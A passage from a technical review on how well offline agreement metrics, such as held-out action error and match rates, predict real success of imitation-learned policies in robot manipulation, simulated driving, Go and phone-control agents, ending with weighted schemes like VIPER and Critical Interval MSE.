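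SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both predict 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%.

### The arm that never starts

Most of that difference comes from trials in which the arm never left its resting position, the most common failure in the study. This happened in 96% of trials for Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings and 47% for SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5.

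No held-out demonstration can show an arm that never starts moving, because the operator always moved it eventually. The recordings come closest in the short wait before the operator's first movement. In those frames the arm is at rest and the recorded action is to keep still, so a policy that has learned to stay at rest predicts them correctly. It may also predict the later frames accurately, since the recorded arm is already moving in them. On the robot, the same policy starts at rest and can stay there until the 30-second limit.

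Cowling tested this explanation by removing the idle opening from the training recordings. In a comparison of Diffusion Policy models matched for data and random seed, success rose from 2 of 40 trials (5%) to 34 of 70 (49%). The retrained models had slightly higher held-out error. Cowling had also removed the idle frames from the held-out recordings, so the two sets of errors aren't strictly comparable, but neither indicated such a large improvement.

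The lighting also contributed. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at roughly 500 lux but ran the main trials in a dimmer room. In a separate test with brighter light, Diffusion Policy models trained on the full recordings started in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. SmolVLA started about equally often in bright and dim light. Held-out demonstrations filmed under the training lights could not have shown this effect either.

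Once the arm had moved, the robot was in situations more like those in the demonstrations, and error predicted success better. For SmolVLA, error had a rank correlation of only −0.18 with the share of trials in which the arm moved, but −0.81 with success in those trials. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the trials in which its arm moved and π0.5 in 73%, so almost all of the remaining gap in overall success came from how often the arm moved at all. Four SmolVLA policies that differed only in random seed had errors within about 1% of each other, but the arm moved in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials.

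But the correlation of −0.81 may be due in large part to the amount of training data. It covers policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and SmolVLA's error follows the number of demonstrations very closely. Cowling doesn't report the correlation among started trials for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, which would show whether error adds any information beyond that number once the arm is moving.

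These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, and Cowling presents them as a case study. Other robots will fail in other ways, and the share of trials that fail because the policy doesn't start could be very different. But the reason held-out demonstrations miss this failure applies wherever an expert always starts and a policy might not.

### Choosing policies by held-out scores

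Earlier studies had found that people who select policies by held-out score can end up with very poor ones. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained policies on simulated tasks and tested checkpoints throughout training. When the task was to fit a square nut over a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of trials, and the one with the lowest held-out loss succeeded in 2.7%. When two arms had to pass a hammer between them, the success rates were 64.0% and 0.7%.

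The best checkpoint's score is slightly inflated because the team picked the highest of many noisy results, but this can't explain a gap of 78 points. In a similar run on the nut task, the final checkpoint had a success rate of 74.0%, compared with 7.3% for the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. Holding out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10% didn't help. Held-out loss was usually lowest early in training and then rose, while the success rate kept rising.

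Cowling saw the same rise in loss with Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. These policies learn by removing artificial noise from recorded actions, and their loss measures how well they do so at every level of noise. Cowling's explanation is that, as training goes on, the network increasingly pulls noisy inputs towards actions it has memorised, which makes it worse at restoring unfamiliar ones. In Cowling's runs, held-out loss rose two- to fivefold, while the error in the actions the policies finally produced stayed roughly level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through. Mandlekar and colleagues used a different kind of policy, so this explanation may not apply to their results.

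Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs, but not to choose between policies. The advice on stopping is less well supported than it sounds, because the robot trials used only final checkpoints, so nobody tested whether success on the robot levelled off when the error did. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) chose its checkpoints by success in simulation because the lowest held-out error didn't reliably identify the best one.

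Policies can also be judged by comparing the states they visit, instead of their actions, with the expert's. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated tasks, using behaviour cloning and two methods that train by acting in the simulator. They then modelled an engineer who has tried 25 combinations of training settings and must pick one without seeing any rewards. The engineer chose either by squared action error or by a distance between the states in the expert's demonstrations and the states the policy reached when it acted.

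Choosing by the distance between states worked better for all three methods and gave average returns close to the expert's. Choosing by action error was sometimes adequate, giving at least 75% of the expert's return in some combinations of method and task. But when the engineer also had to choose between the three methods, action error gave about the same return as always picking behaviour cloning, even where another method was better. Hussenot and colleagues suggest this is because behaviour cloning directly minimises action error and so scores well on that measure. Computing the scores on held-out demonstrations instead of training ones made little difference, which suggests overfitting was not the main problem.

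If we compare the states a policy visits with those the expert visits, a robot arm that never leaves its resting position would do badly, since the expert spends most of each demonstration elsewhere. Rare failures are harder to catch this way, because a policy that drives exactly like the expert but crashes at the end of 2% of trips visits almost the same states. The comparison also requires running the policy, but not defining a reward.

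### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

DAgger addresses the states missing from the demonstrations by asking the expert what to do in states the learner reaches. After a first round of behaviour cloning, each round adds these states, labelled with the expert's answers, to the training data, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. If the car drifts onto the verge, the next round of training includes examples of how to steer back onto the road.

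The same labels can be used for evaluation. The car that copies its previous action at the traffic light matches the driver on 99 of 100 recorded steps. When it drives itself, it brakes for all 100 steps, but the expert would accelerate on the 50 where the light is green, so it matches the expert on only 50% of steps. Similarly, an expert watching an arm that never starts would move it in nearly every frame.

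As in the earlier example of a car that drives off a cliff, this corrects the choice of states but still counts every disagreement equally. A car that pulls away promptly but runs a red light on one step out of 100 still matches the expert on 99% of steps, far more than the car that waits at the green light.

Labels are also harder to reuse than recordings. They cover the states that one policy reached, so an evaluator with ten candidate policies needs labels for ten sets of states.

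Sometimes getting the expert's labels is impractical. Spencer and colleagues point out that a person has to give quick, precise control inputs without feeling or seeing their effect, because the learner is in control. People steer partly by watching how the car responds, so their labels may differ from what they would do if they were driving. De Haan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy gets into. The expert can still label a video of a near miss afterwards, but only if the policy was allowed to get into one.

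To ask less of the expert, de Haan and colleagues train a network that can act as many different policies, each ignoring a different set of inputs, such as the brake light. They then query the expert only about states where these policies disagree most, which takes far fewer labels than DAgger. If no expert is available, they run the policies and compare returns, which requires a reward function and an environment where the policies can fail safely.

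Spencer and colleagues propose a method for teams that have a simulator and a fixed set of demonstrations but no expert to query. The team runs the policy in the simulator to find which states it reaches, then gives more weight to the expert's recorded decisions in those states. In the earlier example, the policy spent ten times as much of its time near the verge as the expert did, so each recorded decision there would get ten times the weight. An evaluator could apply the same weights to the match rate. But the expert must have visited those states at least occasionally, because the method can only reweight recorded decisions.

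A small, specific test may be enough to detect a known failure. Cowling suggests showing each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, when the arm is still at rest, and checking whether the policy's predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The test needs no robot and no new labels, but Cowling hasn't yet checked whether it predicts how often the arm starts moving. Designing such a test also requires knowing about the failure first, and here the evidence came from hundreds of trials on the robot.

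## How well agreement ranks policies in driving, board games and computer use

Robot studies such as Cowling's can test only a few dozen policies, because every trial takes time on a physical machine. Driving researchers can test far more in simulators, where crashes do no damage, so most of the evidence on whether agreement ranks policies correctly comes from driving.

### Steering error and completed trips

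Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks differed in their training data, design and training procedure. An automated expert supplied the demonstrations and worked the throttle and brake during the tests. The team saved each network at several stages of training, measured its steering error on recordings, and counted how many of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town.

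Squared steering error had a Pearson correlation of only 0.39, in absolute value, with the share of trips completed. Pearson's correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. The team had first discarded the half of the networks with the highest error. This tends to weaken a correlation, but it leaves a choice like the one a developer faces, among candidates that all look reasonable.

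| What the team measured on the recordings | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with the expert's steering disturbed | 0.54 |
| Squared error, front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice between left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Error above a set fraction of the expert's steering angle | 0.64 |

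The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled what the front camera would see if the car had turned off course. These images helped more than any change to the formula, which suggests that much of the problem came from which states the recordings covered.

Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second usually turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, this produced a large but brief error in a bend, which barely changed the average error.

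Codevilla and colleagues also simulated a developer who chooses one design option at a time, such as the depth of the network. In 12 such choices, picking the option with the lowest squared error gave the best driving 6 times, and picking by the last measure in the table did so 10 times. Random guessing would have done so 4 or 5 times.

Those improved measures did worse on longer CARLA routes with more traffic. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one driving model, TransFuser, on such routes. Each variant's driving score was the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The measure based on left, straight and right had a correlation of 0.22 with this score, and the one based on a fraction of the expert's angle had 0.56. Giving more weight to errors in frames where the network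 was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, against about 0.61 for the best existing measure. The new measure combines several errors using optimised weights, so the 0.69 may be an overestimate.

### Planners that ignore other cars

A driving policy can have a low error on recorded drives without using camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network called Ego-MLP on the nuScenes recordings. Its only inputs were the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction it faces), plus a driving command such as "turn left". Its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the human's, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, two much larger models that receive both camera images and the car's own motion.

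In 73.9% of nuScenes, the car drives straight ahead, so its present motion predicts the next three seconds well. A rule that continues straight at the current speed had an average error of 0.83 metres, lower than UniAD's 1.03 metres when UniAD received no information about the car's motion. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its detection of other cars collapsed, but its planned paths scored almost as well as before.

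One proposed metric is how often a model's planned path crosses the edge of the road. At a three-second horizon, the rate was 6.6% for Ego-MLP and 3.2% for UniAD. This favours UniAD, which uses camera images while Ego-MLP does not, but neither model was tested by having it control a car.

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let a similar network drive in simulation. They rebuilt 15 real city junctions in CARLA and filled them with recorded traffic, including cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles making U-turns. AD-MLP, which receives only the car's own motion and past path, completed 1% of the scenes, while three camera-based models completed between 30% and 47%. Here AD-MLP also had a much larger displacement error on the recordings, at 8.36 metres compared with about one metre for the camera-based models. With these harder recordings, displacement error did distinguish the policy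 without camera input from the others.

Error was less useful for choosing among the good models. Across the five models with both scores, the rank correlation between error and driving score is −0.7, where −1 would be ideal. But VAD, which had the lowest error (0.89 metres), had a driving score of 62.3, while UniAD had an error of 1.08 metres and a score of 77.6. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have led to a regret of about 15 points.

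### When agreement ranks planners backwards

On another benchmark, the planners closest to the human path tended to drive worst. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared learned planners with hand-written ones in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan has two scores, each out of 100. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human's position and heading, and the closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort.

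| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77. PDM-Open matched the human path best, although it receives the route's centreline and the car's own recent motion but no information about other vehicles. IDM is a formula over twenty years old that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. In one scene, IDM stayed on the road throughout but took a different lane from the human, so it drove well but scored badly for agreement. PDM-Open took the human's lane, but its small errors compounded until it left the road.

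Changing a single setting can raise one score and lower the other. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth of its usual value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

The closed-loop score has its own bias. The simulated cars in this test also follow IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, says this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. However, IDM still beat the best learned planner, 76 to 73, when the other cars replayed their recorded movements. Replaying the human driver's own path among the simulated cars scored only 80, well below PDM-Closed. All the planners also received exact maps and perfect information about nearby objects, which suits hand-written rules. The test therefore shows that agreement ranked these planners badly for nuPlan's simulator, but it gives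 weaker evidence about which would drive best on a street.

### Raising agreement without changing the driving

The same team showed how easily a developer can inflate an agreement score. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, but the open-loop score covers all eight. They extended PDM-Closed with a small network that moves only the last six seconds of each plan closer to where a human would go.

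The resulting planner, PDM-Hybrid, raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84. Its closed-loop scores stayed at 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic, because the car made the same movements. When the team let the network change the first two seconds too, the open-loop score reached 87, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell to 58.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged one open-loop and two closed-loop scores. It scored 83 in open loop and 93 on both closed-loop measures, for an average of about 90. With PDM-Closed's open-loop score of 42, it would have averaged about 76, behind the teams that averaged 87 and 85. The winners acknowledge this and recommend measuring agreement over only the two seconds that affect the driving.

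That would stop this trick but not Ego-MLP's, which has low error because the recordings contain few difficult moments. Either kind of gaming can happen unintentionally. A team that keeps whichever change lowers displacement error will gradually favour policies that extrapolate the car's current motion, because extrapolation gives low error on most recorded frames.

### Safety scores on recorded scenes

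An open-loop test doesn't have to measure agreement. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that takes a policy's four-second plan for a recorded scene and checks whether following it would cause a problem. Wang and colleagues give the formula as

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the policy avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car leaves enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort and EP measures progress along the route. A plan with full marks for everything except progress, where it gets 0.8, scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92, but it would score 0 if it drove into another car.

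The test is open-loop because the policy never has to deal with the results of its plan. But nothing in the formula measures distance from the human's path. A plan that passes a parked van on the right can get full marks even if the human passed on the left, while its displacement error might be several metres. In effect, the formula is a reward function applied to four seconds of imagined driving. Someone had to decide that progress matters two and a half times as much as comfort, which agreement metrics avoid. (A later version also uses the human's behaviour, but only to excuse a violation that the human committed too.)

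To see which kind of score predicts driving better, Wang and colleagues collected published results for models tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. Seven models had both a displacement error and a closed-loop driving score.

| Model | Displacement error (metres) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 |
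| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 |

The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 for these models, but its own figures give ρ = 1 − 6 × 64/(7 × 48) ≈ −0.14, where 64 is the sum of the squared rank differences. The correlation is negative only because of TCP, which is worst on both measures. Without TCP it is +0.37, meaning that models closer to the human path tended to drive slightly worse. With only seven models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Still, choosing UniAD because it has the lowest error would mean accepting a driving score 28 points below Hydra-NeXt's.

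NAVSIM's score ranked models much better. Across eight models, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90. The model with the highest NAVSIM score, DriveSuprim, had a driving score of 83.0, while the highest driving score was 89.2, from SparseDriveV2. Choosing by NAVSIM's score therefore gives a regret of about 6 points, but the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

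The two correlations, −0.14 and 0.90, come from different sets of models and slightly different scoring rules, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. Displacement error ranks those three in exactly the reverse order and the NAVSIM score ranks them correctly, but with only three models, this could easily happen by chance.

The clearest reversal is SafeDrive, which had the third-highest NAVSIM score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues argue that it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow, but their data don't support this well. The scoring rules they used for these eight models report slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. SafeDrive also beat VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on all four NAVSIM measures that varied between models, including progress, yet both beat it in closed loop.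 No reweighting of the NAVSIM formula could therefore put the three in the right order. The cause must be something a four-second plan doesn't reveal, or differences in how the teams set up the two tests.

Among the separate parts of the score, progress had the strongest correlation with driving (0.83) and avoiding collisions had one of the weakest (0.45). Seven of the eight models scored between 97.8 and 98.6 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with driving, so the weak correlation doesn't mean collisions matter less. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests each policy in two four-second stages and reports a strong correlation with eight-second closed-loop scores, particularly for learned planners.

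### One model family at different sizes

The best evidence in favour of agreement comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of the same design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The data covered 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models learned by minimising log loss on the next movements of the car and nearby road users.

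Log loss fell steadily as the team used more computing power for training. The team then briefly retrained models from the series to follow a given route, and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenes where some other road users could react. The number of failed scenes fell along a similar curve. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They attribute contrary results elsewhere to comparing models that differ in many ways at once.

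Their result is less independent of agreement than it sounds, because their definition of failure partly depends on similarity to the human driver. A scene counted as failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human, so a safe but much faster trip would count as a failure. Their curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how collisions alone changed. The team also adjusted each model to be about equally assertive before testing it, which removed one difference in driving style that could have changed the ranking.

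The smaller study *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) did measure collisions separately. In its simulator, cloned policies hit other vehicles and left the road less often as the number of training scenes grew, but these rates levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The study didn't compare the rates with imitation loss.

The performance difference lemma helps explain why ranking by agreement can work within a model family and fail between families. The gap in return between a policy and the expert depends on both the number of disagreements and the average return lost in each. Suppose three sizes of one model disagree with the expert 40, 20 and 10 times per trip, and each disagreement loses 0.005 of return on average. Their gaps are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so counting disagreements ranks them correctly. A model of another design that disagrees 15 times per trip, losing 0.02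 each time on average, has a gap of 0.30, so it ranks second by agreement but last by return.

Making a model larger, with the same inputs and training method, probably reduces harmless and harmful errors together, so the average harm per error changes little. Changing the design can change the kinds of errors a policy makes. A planner that relies on the car's current speed may drive very well on straight roads but fail to stop for a pedestrian. One that produces jagged paths may get a lower return when the controller tries to follow them, as VaVAM did before Zhang and colleagues smoothed its plans.

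The average cost can vary even among policies that share a design. Aich and colleagues' 82 policies were all variants of TransFuser, yet agreement ranked them poorly. They differed in their sensors and image-processing networks, and many ran with part of the network randomly switched off to produce a wider range of driving ability. Da Col and colleagues found an outright reversal within one model, LTFv6, when they changed its training. Agreement is most trustworthy when policies differ only in scale.

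Even then, scale may explain both trends, as the number of demonstrations apparently did for Cowling's robot policies. Waymo's curves show that a bigger training budget lowers both loss and failures. They don't show that, of two models trained with the same budget, the one with the lower loss drives better, and developers often have to choose between such models.

### Go

Go is a cleaner test than driving because a program either wins or loses, which makes the return easy to measure. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional player. They trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, and it matched 57.0% of moves in games it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Among their networks, small improvements in accuracy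 led to large improvements in playing strength.

At a match rate of 57%, the network would choose a different move from the human about 32 times per game, since a game lasts roughly 150 moves, or 75 for each side. It can still be a strong player because most positions offer several good moves, so many of these different moves lose little or nothing.

AlphaGo's developers then trained a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, rewarding only wins. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that imitated humans. But the imitating network worked better for suggesting moves to AlphaGo's search, which looks ahead before choosing one. The developers thought this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on one. A policy that agrees more with people can therefore be more useful in a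 search despite playing worse on its own.

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. The human-trained network correctly predicted about 54% of professional moves, and AlphaGo Zero about 49%. But AlphaGo Zero was the better player within 24 hours of training, and after 72 hours it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

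The two results are compatible. While programs were weaker than the people they copied, networks that predicted those people's moves better usually played better. Once a program could outplay its expert, some of the moves on which they disagreed were improvements, but the match rate still counted them as errors. Of the last two networks, the one with the higher match rate lost to the other.

### Phone and computer tasks

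Developers of AI agents that operate phones and computers face the same choice between offline and online tests. An offline test shows the agent each screen from a recorded demonstration and checks whether it taps, types or scrolls as the person did. AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey are collections of such recordings. An online test gives the agent a working phone and checks whether it completes the task. AndroidWorld, a widely used online test, has 116 tasks on an emulated phone and uses programmed rules to determine success, as *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) describes.

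An offline test counts a task as complete only if every step matches the person's. If steps match independently, an agent that matches 95% of them would complete about 36% of 20-step tasks, and one that matches 90% would complete about 12%. A small difference in step accuracy therefore becomes a large difference in offline task success, as *UItron* (2025) observed among real agents. In an online test, an agent that opens the wrong menu can go back and try again, and it can also take a route that the person didn't.

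*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compared the two tests on six models. The test in the semi-online column still uses recordings and compares each action with the reference.

| Model | Steps matched, offline | Steps matched, semi-online | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
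| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

The offline match rate has a rank correlation of 0.66 with task completion and explains 48% of the variation in it (R² = 0.48). It separates the three best models from the other three, but it poorly predicts how many tasks each model completes. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched slightly fewer steps than Qwen2.5-VL-3B but completed four times as many tasks.

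Choosing by match rate would still have been nearly harmless here, because it selects UI-Venus-72B, which is only 1.1 points behind the best model, or about one task out of 116. That gap is well within the noise. *Coati* (2026) reports that three runs of a more recent agent completed 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, an average of 86.5%.

*UI-S1* (2025) proposed the semi-online approach because it found that the usual offline match rates on AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey correlated only weakly with success in live tests. In its version, the agent works through a recorded task with its own earlier outputs, rather than the demonstrator's, as its history. The score is the average of the mean share of steps completed per task and the share of tasks completed in full. An agent that completes all ten steps of one task and five out of ten in another completes 75% of steps on average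 and 50% of tasks in full, so it scores 62.5%.

This score had an R² of 0.93 with online success, compared with 0.62 for the semi-online match rate in the six-model comparison. The two studies used different models and slightly different scores, and *UI-S1* was testing a measure of its own design, so the lower figure is probably the safer guide to new models. In the six-model comparison, the rank correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.77 only because Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking were put in the right order.

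Using the agent's own history removes only part of the difference between the two tests, because the screens still come from the demonstration. Of 32 failures that *Coati* examines, 14 occurred because the agent stopped early and 10 because it ran out of steps after an app seemed to open on a blank screen. A normal demonstration would be unlikely to include the blank screens. Comparing the agent with the demonstration could reveal an early stop, but the stop would be one mismatched step among many and would count the same as a wrong tap that the agent could have undone.

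## Weighting agreement by what is at stake

Agreement metrics don't measure how much harm a mismatch does, so one possible fix is to weight each disagreement by how much it reduces the return.

### A score that equals the return gap

In the ideal version, the policy runs for many episodes, and the evaluator adds up the disagreement cost of every action it takes. By the performance difference lemma, the average total per episode is exactly J(π_E) − J(π). Unlike the match rate, this score would correctly rank policies A and B from the earlier 100-step example.

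But this score has requirements that agreement was attractive for avoiding. Someone has to run the policy and write a reward function, and finding the Q-value of a mistake means making or simulating the mistake and watching how well the expert recovers. An evaluator who can run the policy and has a reward function could just average the rewards, with no weights at all. Using the expert's recorded states doesn't avoid the problem either, because Swamy and colleagues' version of the lemma for those states needs the Q-values of the policy under test.

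Exact weights would still be useful for finding the step at which a policy lost return. The expert's Q-values are also the same for every candidate, so an evaluator comparing ten policies would need to estimate them only once.

Approximate weights are easier to obtain, but they may have to be extreme. Suppose, in the same example, an evaluator counts a mistake at a critical step w times as heavily as any other. A makes 0.02 critical mistakes per episode and B makes about ten ordinary ones, so B scores better only if w is above 500. An evaluator who guessed a weight of 100 would still choose A.

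### Where the weights can come from

One option is to train a network to predict Q-values from episodes with known rewards. Ciftci and colleagues point out that measures such as the best Q-value minus the average need accurate predictions for every action, including ones no sensible policy would take. SCRIM needs accurate predictions only for actions close to the policy's own.

People can also supply weights: an expert who is already saying what they would have done could rate how much it matters that the policy did something else. This doesn't require any failures in trials, but it relies on the expert to foresee the consequences of a mistake they might never make.

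Some robotics teams instead estimate how much each recorded action advanced the task. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does this for attempts where a person and a robot share control. After three rounds of further training, weighting by progress gave success rates of 92%, 35% and 93% for three robot models, compared with 63%, 14% and 55% for equal weights. The gap was only 2 to 6 percentage points after the first round. These weights reward useful actions rather than penalise costly mistakes, and better training results don't show that the same weights would rank finished policies correctly.

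Rules of thumb take even less effort, but the two that Ciftci and colleagues tried in training did worse than equal weights. One used distance to the object, which hardly changes once the gripper is holding it, so it can't distinguish a delicate placement from an easy transfer. The other used small movements, which occur at every change of phase, whether or not an error there matters.

An evaluator who can't settle on one set of weights can try several. Suppose a policy runs a red light once in 1,000 trips and loses 0.5 in return per trip through its other mistakes. If the penalty for running a red light is between 10 and 1,000, the return gap is between 0.51 and 1.5. Swamy and colleagues bound the gap in a similar way, by taking the largest value over a set of possible Q-functions. The bound holds if the true Q-function is in the set, but a wide set can make it too loose to separate two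 policies.

### VIPER

VIPER avoids the shortage of Q-values by imitating an expert that already has them. Bastani and colleagues start with a neural network that plays a game well and extract a small decision tree from it. A network trained by Q-learning estimates the Q-value of every action, so the weights come free. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Play a batch of episodes, with the expert in control in the first round and the latest tree in control after that.
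2. Label each state reached with the expert's action, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V_E(s) − min_a Q_E(s, a), which is the return lost by taking the worst action there.
4. Draw a new training set from the data, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Train a tree on the new set to predict the expert's action.

At the end, VIPER returns the best tree from any round.

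Suppose the data contain one state with a stopped lorry ahead, with weight 0.89, and 99 open-road states, each with weight 0.01. The lorry state makes up 1% of the data but, on average, 0.89/(0.89 + 0.99), or 47%, of the new training set.

The weight depends only on the state, so an ordinary tree-learning program can do the rest. No action costs more than w(s), which means that

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ E_π[ sum of w(s_h) over the steps where π disagrees ].

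A low weighted error on the tree's own states therefore guarantees a small return gap. But a harmless disagreement in a dangerous state counts as much as a fatal one. In the earlier example of a ditch on the left, the weight is 1.00 even if the tree only steers slightly to the right.

Some expert networks give action probabilities but no Q-values. VIPER then uses log π_E(a | s) in their place, so the weights reflect the expert's confidence, which may have little to do with the stakes.

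Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, which uses equal weights, on the Atari game Pong. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods train on states that the tree itself reaches, so the difference comes mainly from the weights. But this result is from a single game, and the advantage hasn't held up well elsewhere. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) found VIPER no better overall than a DAgger-like method for small trees. On cart-pole, trees of depth 8 scored 480 out of 500 with VIPER and 476 without the weights. Bastani and colleagues report a perfect cart-pole score, but they used an easier version with only 200 steps.

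The evidence for training on the learner's own states is firmer. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) found that DAgger, which trains on those states, produced better small policies than behaviour cloning. Neither method weights states by what is at stake in them.

When several policies act together, the weights also depend on what the others do. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extracted trees for two defenders that must cover two targets at once. Applying VIPER to each defender separately gave an average success rate of 33% against a range of opponents, compared with 24% for trees trained on the experts' episodes with equal weights. These two methods differ in their training states as well as their weights. Growing the trees jointly and averaging each weight over the other players' possible actions raised the success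 rate to 77%. Restoring the old weights lowered performance, so the new weights contributed to the gain.

VIPER also depends on the quality of its expert. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that VIPER did well when Q-learning had produced a good network, but when Q-learning had failed, VIPER did worse than a method that optimises the tree's return directly. A bad network gives VIPER bad actions to copy as well as bad weights, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the weights.

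Vos and Verwer removed both problems by giving VIPER an optimal expert with exact Q-values. One of their tasks is to cross a slippery 12-by-12 grid without falling into a hole. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and a directly optimised tree of the same depth scored 0.68. VIPER's tree had wasted branches on a part of the grid that only the expert reaches. Exact Q-values don't prevent this because they are calculated as if the expert takes over after each mistake, as at the junction with the cliff road.

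### Critical Interval MSE

VIPER uses weights to train a better policy, while Huang and colleagues use them to score finished policies, which tests more directly whether weighting fixes an agreement metric. Their metric, Critical Interval MSE (CI-MSE), measures squared action error only in the decisive moments of a demonstration and gives every other moment zero weight. They avoided intermediate weights because tuning them would make the metric more fragile.

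A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, finds these moments by inspecting a video of each demonstration. It receives the same written instructions for every task and no worked examples. It scans the whole video first, then looks at frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible boundary. The instructions tell it to mark three kinds of moment:

- the robot is about to make deliberate contact with an object, starting about 5 cm away
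- the robot is positioning something precisely near its target, starting about 10 cm away
- the robot is doing something visibly difficult or risky, such as handling a fragile object.

Long transfers, idling after success and returning to rest don't count. If the demonstrator tries the same thing several times, the model marks only the last attempt.

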